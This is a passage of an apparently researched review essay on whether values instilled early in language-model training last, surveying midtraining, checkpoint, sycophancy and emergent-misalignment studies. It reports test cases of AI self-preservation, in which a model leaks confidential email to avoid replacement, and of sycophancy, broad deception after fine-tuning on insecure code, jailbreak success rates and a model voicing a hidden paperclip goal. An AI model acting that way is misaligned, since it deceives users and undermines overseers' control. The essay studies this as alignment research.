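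The good behaviour didn't protect the models from harmful data. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad advice can make it behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. The model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI was no more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The early documents changed the models' default behaviour, but a small amount of bad data could still override that change.

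### A larger model and harder tests

Two-option questions are an easy test. The models were also small, and their post-training was simpler than that of current commercial systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same midtraining documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

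On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The order did not hold on other tests. In chat evaluations, which included a check against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour and a test for deception based on real conversations, the two models trained on extra documents scored about the same in most cases, and both usually scored at least as well as the model trained without them. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. In agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

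OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may simply make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. That would also fit the surprising results for misbehaving AI and 4chan posts. This explanation is still a guess, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

The experiment did not directly test timing, because the documents always came between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI notes that earlier insertion might have a more lasting effect, but says it did not try this because midtraining is easier to test safely and so more likely to be adopted. The experiment does show that a large effect on the two-option questions may not carry over to realistic tasks. This caveat also applies to documents added throughout pretraining, since the 9 per cent figure comes from the same questions.

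### Teaching the rules before the examples

A specification is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss such a specification, after pretraining but before fine-tuning on example conversations. Their idea is that example conversations alone leave open what the model should learn from them.

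In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics.

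A more serious test put the model in charge of a company's email. It discovers there that it may be replaced, and it has the chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and applied the method to two models with 32 billion weights:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
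|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents totaled 41 million tokens, a tiny share of the models' pretraining data. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as many example conversations in fine-tuning to reach the same result. When the specification only listed rules, some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules nearly eliminated this.

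Li, Wichers and colleagues also increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually caught up with the approach that used the documents. Both came close to zero harmful actions, so a harder test might still separate them. But the pattern resembles a sensitive period more than a critical one, because later training without the documents made up the difference with many more examples. The documents themselves were also introduced only after pretraining had finished.

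*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* follows up on this work with Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, and reports that fine-tuning on chat examples instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

None of these experiments compares adding the data in midtraining with adding it earlier, probably in part because of the cost. Most researchers start from a finished base model and cannot change what it was trained on first. Tice and colleagues trained their own models, at roughly 35,000 dollars each, and could afford only one run of each kind.

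Researchers can at least match the amount of training between models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) midtrained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 13.6 million tokens of documents about animal welfare, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary educational text. The control model got twice as much ordinary text and no animal welfare documents, so the training differed only in content. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to test concern for animals partly because existing alignment work does not aim at it, so ordinary post-training is less likely to teach it by accident and confound the comparison.

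### Which position won

| Study | Positions tested | Same dose? | Which position won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | From the start; last 50%; last 10% | No: 3.3, 1.7 and 0.3 billion tokens | From the start |
| Biderman and colleagues, pronouns | Last 21%; last 7% | No, and no early position | No comparison with early; late swaps reduced bias |
| Biderman and colleagues, memorisation | Every position | Yes | None |
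| Sam and colleagues, ordinary decoding | After 0, 20, 60 and 100% | No: 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens with safety data in the mixture | 20 to 60% |
| Sam and colleagues, SafeBeam | The same | No | 0%, except against optimised attacks |
| Tice and colleagues, before post-training | Throughout; midtraining; very end | No: about 5.5, 0.5 and 0.5 billion tokens | Very end |
| Tice and colleagues, after post-training | The same | No | Throughout, with the very end close behind |
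| OpenAI | Between pretraining and post-training | One position only | No comparison; effect faded on realistic tests |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Between pretraining and fine-tuning | One position only | No comparison; large effect at 41 million tokens |

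## When dispositions appear in training and whether later training removes them

Retraining a language model with its data in a different order is expensive, but developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test successive checkpoints to see when a disposition first becomes measurable and how later stages of training affect it. This method works on models of realistic size. Because it doesn't vary the order of the data, it can show when a change happened but not whether it had to happen then.

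### Gender bias in a small model

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained three copies of a small language model on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, going through the text 40 times. The model was an LSTM, a kind of network common before transformers. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and one position in the list came to carry most of the information about whether a word is male or female. The model settled on that position about 30 per cent of the way through the first pass, less than 1 per cent of the way through its training.

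They also measured whether the model treated a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. This bias fluctuated during the first pass, reached about 0.3 on their scale and stayed there for the other 39 passes.

The apparent early window may simply reflect how soon the model has read enough examples of a bias. The model that Van der Wal and colleagues studied associated "nurse" with women sooner than it did "receptionist", and "nurse" appears 783 times in the text while "receptionist" appears only 66 times. By the end, the model strongly associated both words with women, so a bias that shows up later can also become strong. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that correcting the word representations can reduce the bias in the model's behaviour.

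### Directions for character and morality

Larger models also represent traits of character early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 for four traits: evil, humour, impoliteness and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. At each checkpoint, the model continued texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character without it. The researchers kept the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait and averaged the model's internal activity at one layer, giving $\bar h^+$ with the trait and $\bar h^-$ without it. The difference is called a persona vector:

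$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

To find out whether the vector affects behaviour, they added it to the activity $h$ at that layer while the model answered neutral prompts:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activity and $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the answers become more evil, the vector has captured something the model uses when it writes.

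Working vectors existed within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the earliest checkpoints wrote too poorly to be tested. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still barely usable at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest were only loosely similar to their final versions (a cosine of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction).

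A vector for evil that appears early in training reflects the model's ability to write evil characters, which it needs to continue a novel. It doesn't show that the model's own character has formed, because the same weights can also write kind characters. Post-training affected which of these characters the assistant resembles. Pushing the model towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after preference training than before it.

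*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar split between what Olmo 3 can represent and what it does. After 1,000 of about 1.4 million updates, the directions that separate moral from neutral text already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their final pretraining version, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the directions by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them.

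Refusal developed differently. The direction that separates requests the finished model refuses from those it answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the equivalent direction in the base model. Matched random comparisons rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor, but that precursor came no closer to the final direction over 13 pretraining checkpoints. These results come from a single-author preprint, although *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the first half of its findings. That study found that base models already had separate directions for several moral concepts, which post-training adjusted but did not create.

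These results suggest that learning values is more like the swapped-label experiment on image classifiers than the blur experiment, because the base model already distinguishes right from wrong and may only need to learn how to act on that distinction. We don't know whether the moral directions have an early critical period, because nobody has withheld text about morality at the start of pretraining and supplied it later.

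### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy has the most extensive checkpoint record. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial presents a short first-person story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The experimenters write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". A user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is

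$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

where $r$ is the planted verdict and "flip" is the probability that the model abandons it. A score of 0.5 means that the user's disagreement makes the model 50 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than an irrelevant remark does.

The tendency appeared at different times in different models:

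| Model | When the score rose |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 billion weights | Already high at the first published checkpoint, with no trend afterwards |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | From 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining |
| Apertus v1, 8 billion weights | From 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning |

Huang and Cai connect the jump in Olmo 3 to the instruction data that enters at midtraining. The learning rate also rises about sevenfold at that point, so either could have caused the jump, and they say their method doesn't isolate a cause. The score just before the jump is also hard to interpret because the model's verdicts were already unstable. At the end of the first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 changed its planted verdict 46 per cent of the time after a neutral remark.

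In most of the models, sycophancy was present before post-training, as we would expect from step 4 of the argument for starting early. But post-training changed the score by a median of 0.11, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. It also determined which questions a model gives in on. For example, two chat models built on the same Llama 3.1 base model responded differently to disagreement on the peanut story. One model's probability of flipping rose from 0.12 to 0.94, and the other's rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

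Huang and Cai tried to use earlier checkpoints to predict the pattern of giving in to pressure across all 240 stories for six released models, after allowing for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. A model's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining error, while its base model removed at most 15 per cent. For five versions of Olmo 3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the base model predicted much more, 33 to 94 per cent on a similar measure. How much of the early pattern survives seems to depend on how much later training disturbs it.

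### Opinions during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed opinions through post-training. They used base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?". Another language model judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. For each stance $s$, they measured how far its average probability $v(s)$ moved between the start $t$ and end $t'$ of a training stage:

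$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

They also measured how much of the stage had passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning changed models' opinions quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38 and were near their peak after 9 per cent of the steps. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. Neither dataset was made to teach opinions, but 72 per cent of sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca examples were supportive, which matches these shifts.

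Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Still, most opinions stayed close to where fine-tuning had left them, which might suggest a small critical period at the start of post-training.

Bhatia and colleagues checked whether the opinions were stuck. They found that the better and worse answers in the preference pairs differed mostly in tone and length, and seldom in opinion, so they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, training for support moved the smallest Llama model by 0.53 on immigration. Training against its existing leaning moved it only part of the way. With PPO, an older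 method that penalises the model for departing from its fine-tuned version, opinions barely moved, but weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Uninformative data and an adjustable penalty thus held the opinions in place. The experiments on German and English also produced a critical period only when the researchers added such a penalty.

Other dispositions also changed at the training stage whose data dealt with them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during preference training. A reasoning version, whose preference pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than an assistant's conduct, went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), age bias in hiring decisions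 worsened during supervised fine-tuning of Olmo models and hardly changed afterwards.

Google DeepMind has reported something similar for much stronger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), its researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the resulting models scored very close to the production models, which had gone through the full post-training. Both shared the same pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much pretraining contributed. But if a critical period for safe behaviour closed during Gemini's pretraining, it evidently didn't stop fine-tuning from producing safety behaviour close to that of the production models.

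### Why the date of first appearance is not enough

Hubel and Wiesel discovered the critical period by depriving kittens of normal vision. Watching normal kittens learn to see would have revealed little, because the age at which an ability matures does not predict when deprivation can harm it, as the children with cataracts showed.

Checkpoint studies track normal development, since every model in them received its usual data in the usual order. The data that taught a trait early also generally kept arriving. A trait may therefore appear early because common text teaches it quickly. Only an experiment that withheld that text early and supplied it later could show whether early exposure matters.

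### Elasticity and the size of datasets

Other studies examine whether later training overwrites the effects of earlier training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens can be given short codes. Ji and colleagues therefore treat training as the compression of one pool of datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2, \dots$, in which the probability $p$ that the model learns for a piece of text is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

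$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i p^{\mathcal{D}_i}\,|\mathcal{D}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set added afterwards. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the first two. Adding more of $\mathcal{D}_3$ worsens both fits, but at different speeds:

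$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \quad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". With Olmo 3's token counts for pretraining and post-training, $k$ is about 130. Up to those constants, the model would lose its fit to the post-training data 130 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end and pulled with a force $F$:

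$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\Vert\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far the model's predictions $P_\theta$ are from those that would suit dataset $i$. The larger the dataset, the less this distance changes, just as a stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

These formulas treat all the data as a single pool, so they give the same result whether the alignment data comes before or after the web text. If the theory is right, the effect of a billion tokens of value data is equally easy to remove wherever they appear in training, and a developer who wants the values to last should use more value data. That could justify spreading value data throughout pretraining, where there is room for a lot of it, but not putting it first.

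Treating the data as a pool is also the theory's weak point. If training data really worked this way, alignment data making up less than 1 per cent of the pool would barely change most answers, but post-training changes them a great deal. Recent data evidently has an influence out of proportion to its share of the pool, and the theory doesn't account for this.

In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on one third of a dataset at a time, saving a copy after each third. They then trained a later copy on answers written by an earlier one, which is a step back towards the base model. They also trained the earlier copy on the later one's answers, a step forwards. The step back had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the losses on general instructions were 0.159 backwards and 0.202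 forwards. In other cases the gap was tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for a larger Llama 2 on safety conversations. The two steps use different target answers, so the loss may be lower going backwards simply because the earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

In the second kind of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one sort, such as positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite sort. Models trained on more of the first sort deteriorated faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models pretrained on more data. The effect of more pretraining fits elasticity, but also the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in a heavily pretrained model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, they didn't test elasticity systematically across pretraining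 and alignment.

The effect of later training depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Tice and colleagues saw no drift back after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and programming. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had acquired compassion for animals in midtraining. Post-training for helpfulness weakened the compassion, while post-training on code preserved it, with two datasets and two training methods. Code rarely raises questions about animals, so training on it does little to change how a model answers them.

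### Knowledge that a model never learned

Missing knowledge seems to be much harder to restore than a disposition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from a model's training data to make an openly released model harder to misuse, even for people who deliberately retrain it. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They flagged suspicious documents by keyword, and in some versions then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of midtraining documents, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

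The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 further updates on 300 million tokens about it. Earlier post-training safeguards typically failed within a few hundred updates. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

This is a recovery test, and the strongest evidence for a critical period would be that no amount of late data restores the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues didn't show that. They used a lot of late data for fine-tuning, but it was only about 0.05 per cent of the tokens the models had originally trained on. The filter also ran throughout the original training, so the experiment can't show whether the early or the late part of the missing text mattered more. It is equally plausible that a model needs a lot of text to learn a subject, whenever in training that text appears.

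To teach a model hazardous biology that was removed from its earlier training data, late training has to supply a great many separate facts, most of which the model can't work out from the remaining text. Making a model honest, by contrast, mostly requires getting it to choose one kind of answer over another when it can already produce both. An instruction in the prompt can make a model more candid immediately, but it can't give the model the contents of a textbook it has never read.

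Ordinary text, including novels, court reports and history books, is full of deception, so developers can't prevent a model from learning what it is. If they could, the case would be harder to decide.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, though the training examples contained nothing like those answers. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

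A model's dispositions can change after very little training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports broad misalignment after 40 steps of training on insecure code, whereas a typical pretraining run takes more than a million steps. Stopping at step 8 preserved the coding skill and left the model aligned. If pretraining fixed dispositions firmly, a few dozen later updates on a narrow task shouldn't be able to cause broad misalignment.

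Several studies found that the misalignment is also quick to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misbehaviour, even when those answers came from a different subject than the bad ones. The paper limits the claim to this type of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two more papers that found quick ways to realign such models.

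Two other papers suggest that the repair may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. One such model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data, it still misbehaved noticeably on two of the eight questions.

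Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They reproduced the original effect, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length in the two datasets. One possible explanation is that a model that has only learned to give short answers looks realigned because it has less opportunity to say something bad. Misalignment was also sensitive to this kind of surface feature.

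The misbehaviour that remains under a coding prompt is a lasting trace, like the trace of German that made relearning faster in speech models. But this one came from fine-tuning at the very end of training. Evidently, later training can hide the effects of an experience without removing them, even if the experience didn't come early.

Training on insecure code may have brought out a character the model had already learned in pretraining, which would reconcile emergent misalignment with an early window. Pretraining included text about villains throughout, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable evil vector almost from the start. If this explanation is right, late training can select among characters learned in pretraining, but these experiments don't show whether it could create one that pretraining had left out.

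### Shallow but movable

None of these studies gave models the same data at different times, so none meets the first of the three tests. They come closer to meeting the test of persistence under later training, and a few include some form of recovery.

| Study | Same dose, different timing | Persistence under later training | Recovery with late training |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | No | No, only more of the same text | No, though correcting the word representations can reduce bias |
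| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | No | Yes, for internal directions | No |
| Reblitz-Richardson | No | Yes, for moral and refusal directions | No |
| Huang and Cai | No | Yes, by observation only | No |
| Bhatia and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly: contrasting preference data moves opinions |
| Ji and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Helpfulness Hurts* | No | Yes | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | No, later training was on the missing subject | Yes, with a late dose of up to 0.05 per cent |
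| Emergent misalignment studies | No | Yes | Yes, though some of the recovery is partial or disputed |

There is little direct evidence that values instilled early in training are harder to undo than values added later. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the early values lasted better, but they came with a much larger dose and gave no extra protection against narrowly bad advice. Supporters of early instillation can point to how easily narrow fine-tuning or a few hundred contrary examples can undo post-training. But this is a reason to instill values earlier only if early values would be harder to undo.

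The same experiments count against a critical period, because whatever makes a good disposition easy to disturb late in training also makes a bad one easy to correct. If a model's character became fixed in pretraining, 40 steps of training on insecure code wouldn't corrupt it, but post-training couldn't improve it much either. Current models are closer to having the opposite problem, since they remain changeable for as long as anyone keeps training them.

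For a developer, this makes the last data at least as important as the first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* recommends giving priority to checking that data near the end of training is correct, but this may not be simple. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers found that removing fine-tuning examples that displayed unwanted traits often did surprisingly little to keep the traits out of the model.

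## Whether the comparison carries from vision to values

Most advocates of early value training make modest claims, such as that early tendencies are hard to change. Few claim outright that language models have a critical period for values, which is a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

### What the advocates claim

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) come closest to asserting a critical period. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, they write that by the time post-training begins, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed". They want developers to commit to values from the first training token, much as a child needs a stable environment to grow up in. To support the claim about the window, they cite a theoretical paper on the limits of alignment, not an experiment on timing. The analogy with children is also weak, since people's social and political attitudes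 are most open to change at around 20, long after sight has matured.

Tice and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest that early tendencies may be hard to overwrite because of elasticity and because a model sees a large share of its data in pretraining. Both reasons concern the amount of data rather than its timing. After comparing training schedules, they concluded that their method "may not need to be applied from the start".

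*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) classes a value as "pre-train locked" if no method less resource-intensive than further pretraining shifts it past a set threshold. Its remedy is further pretraining on documents that favour the desired value, so a "locked" value can still be changed, but doing so takes more resources.

Scott Alexander's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* compares childhood to a training run to explain human preferences, and makes no claim about the values of AI systems. A cousin of Alexander's bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was upset when it burst in his mouth, and still won't eat tomatoes in his thirties. Alexander suggests that children, like networks early in training, learn at a high rate, so a single event can change them a lot. The event may leave them with a trapped prior, a belief so strong that it colours all later experience, and an adult's smaller updates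 can't shift it. He admits that this doesn't explain why the tomato had a lasting effect on his cousin while a childhood scare at the beach, when he thought he would drown, had none on him. If a high learning rate opens the window, a developer can reopen it in midtraining, so the account gives little reason to start instilling values at the first token.

Minder and colleagues cite the blurred-picture experiments and say only that timing effects in language models "might resemble critical periods in vision". But they make a much stronger claim in their conclusion, that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". *From Model Training to Model Raising* shares three of its five authors with their paper, so the two are not independent. Their paper still offers the best experimental evidence for starting early.

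### The best evidence for starting early

Minder and colleagues inserted their first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the total. Half of the annotated text came from harmful documents and half from harmless ones. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining and models trained on the same comments only in midtraining then went through identical fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

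They tested the models on questions about the constitution (the document setting out the desired values), on moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted, and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows by how much the models with comments throughout outperformed those with comments only in midtraining.

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
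|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky option in dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |
| All questions about the constitution | ahead | ahead by a similar amount |
| Resisting jailbreaks | level or slightly behind | level or slightly behind |

This is the best-matched comparison of timing for values so far, and the lead on the harder tests grew with scale. It favours at least a sensitive period, but the design can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of spreading the comments out.

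The learning rate may also matter. Minder and colleagues use "midtraining" for the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when the learning rate normally falls. If it fell in their runs, the late comments came when each update was small. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate for midtraining and found that late documents worked well. This difference could explain why the two groups disagree, but nobody has run the comparison that would test it.

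The gain on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning, the last stage of training. It appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations came from the same kind of source as the comments and the answers were written to express the same character. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding and describe it as brittle. When they used the original answers from public datasets, the gain largely disappeared.

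After the finished models were trained further on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset, every model's values got worse, but those with early comments stayed ahead. The early comments gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, whose success rate on one test rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored performance in all the models. The early values therefore lasted to some extent, but a small amount of later safety training did about as much good for models that lacked them.

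### Taking input away and adding it

In a deprivation experiment, a network ends up worse than normal because it is denied something that normal training would supply. Instilling values adds something that normal training lacks, and the harm from deprivation doesn't suggest that an addition would help. Similarly, the harm a kitten suffers from a closed eye doesn't suggest that extra light would benefit a kitten with both eyes open.

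An advocate of instilling values early can reply that ordinary pretraining is itself a form of deprivation, like covering one eye in the vision experiments. Aydin and colleagues point out that during pretraining a model reads many conversations without taking part in any, and only starts to act in a role afterwards. By that standard, all of today's models were deprived during pretraining, so we have no undeprived model to compare them with.

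The reply is fair, but the missing experience would then be more like darkness than blur. Text without a first-person role contains no information about how the model itself should act, and networks recovered more easily from uninformative noise than from blur. The stack exercise supports the advocates better. It was added to normal training and helped a small language model most when it came first. But it improved a reasoning skill, and nobody has shown the same effect for a value.

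### Edges and values

In the vision experiments, the lasting harm was to low-level features, and networks trained on upside-down pictures recovered fully. In speech models, the traces of a lost language were mostly in the lowest layers. Plantinga and colleagues point to a similar split in people. Korean adoptees in Sweden had an advantage in telling Korean sounds apart, but scored below non-adopted Swedish speakers when judging Korean grammar.

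On this account, the more that depends on a feature, the harder it is to revise, and by that measure honesty looks high-level. A model has to draw on much of what it knows about people and language to decide whether to admit a mistake, but its grammar and arithmetic don't depend on that decision.

The best reply is that values rest on concepts such as harm, trust and deception, which may form early. A model that already had these concepts might learn more about loyalty from every later novel in its training data, so teaching them early would help throughout training.

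Ordinary text seems to supply moral concepts almost at once. Without any special data, Olmo 3 had internal directions that separated moral from neutral text after about 1,000 of its 1.4 million updates. If moral concepts have a critical period, normal pretraining probably supplies them in time. That would be a stronger reason to keep moral content in the early data than to add more. Moral concepts also don't guarantee good values, since a model can use an understanding of deception to lie as well as to be honest.

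Aydin and colleagues want to make values foundational by design. They would rewrite the training data as the experience of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* would begin with a remark such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". This would tie all the model's skills to the character that holds the values, which should make the skills harder to misuse.

Minder and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing the direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusals. None of the models still refused reliably, but their general abilities were unaffected, so these abilities didn't depend on refusal. The models with early comments scored lower on the constitution and the dilemmas, though they kept their lead. Their values therefore seem to lie deeper than their refusals, as advocates hope, but this test doesn't show whether abilities depend on values.

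### Blurred pictures and mixed text

In the blur experiment, the network is trained only on blurred images until the deficit ends. A language model is trained on text by both honest and dishonest people from the first batch, so, unlike blurred images, which lack fine detail, its early data isn't missing the information needed to represent honesty.

The mixture can still be bad on one subject, and AI is probably one such subject. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model this goal, and more likely that the model drew on pretraining text about AI characters.

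A skewed portrayal of AI is the strongest form of deficit that mixed text could contain, and it resembles Pawlak's experiment, which blurred only some classes of image. But the skew isn't evidence that a critical period has closed, because Tice and colleagues corrected it late as well as early, including by adding documents about well-behaved AI at the very end of pretraining. It is a good reason to add such documents at some point.

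### Losing a skill and choosing a behaviour

A kitten that has lost the use of an eye can't choose to see with it, whereas a base model that continues stories about both an honest clerk and a swindler can already produce honest and dishonest behaviour. Post-training has to make one of them the default.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue on Anthropic's alignment blog that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a person's next words requires some model of that person. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, roughly as readers of a novel meet a character rather than the author.

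Marks and colleagues take emergent misalignment as evidence for their view. Someone who slips flaws into code is probably malicious, so training on insecure code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The broad misalignment no longer appears when the user's prompt in the training examples asks for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. Writing bad code on request is weak evidence about a person's character. Marks and colleagues also cite a study that found a direction in chat models corresponding to the Assistant. This direction was already present before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters.

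This account gives another reason to compare value training to relabelling pictures and to expect post-training to change dispositions easily, as it changed opinions in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

The best reply accepts the account but draws the opposite conclusion, because post-training can only select a character that pretraining has made available. Some traits that developers want, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself, are rare in human stories. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding descriptions of characters with these traits to the training data.

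Minder and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article, at about 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the model without them never did. This shows that something learned only in pretraining can affect what the assistant says. It doesn't test whether fine-tuning could also have taught the article, because the fine-tuning data no longer contained it.

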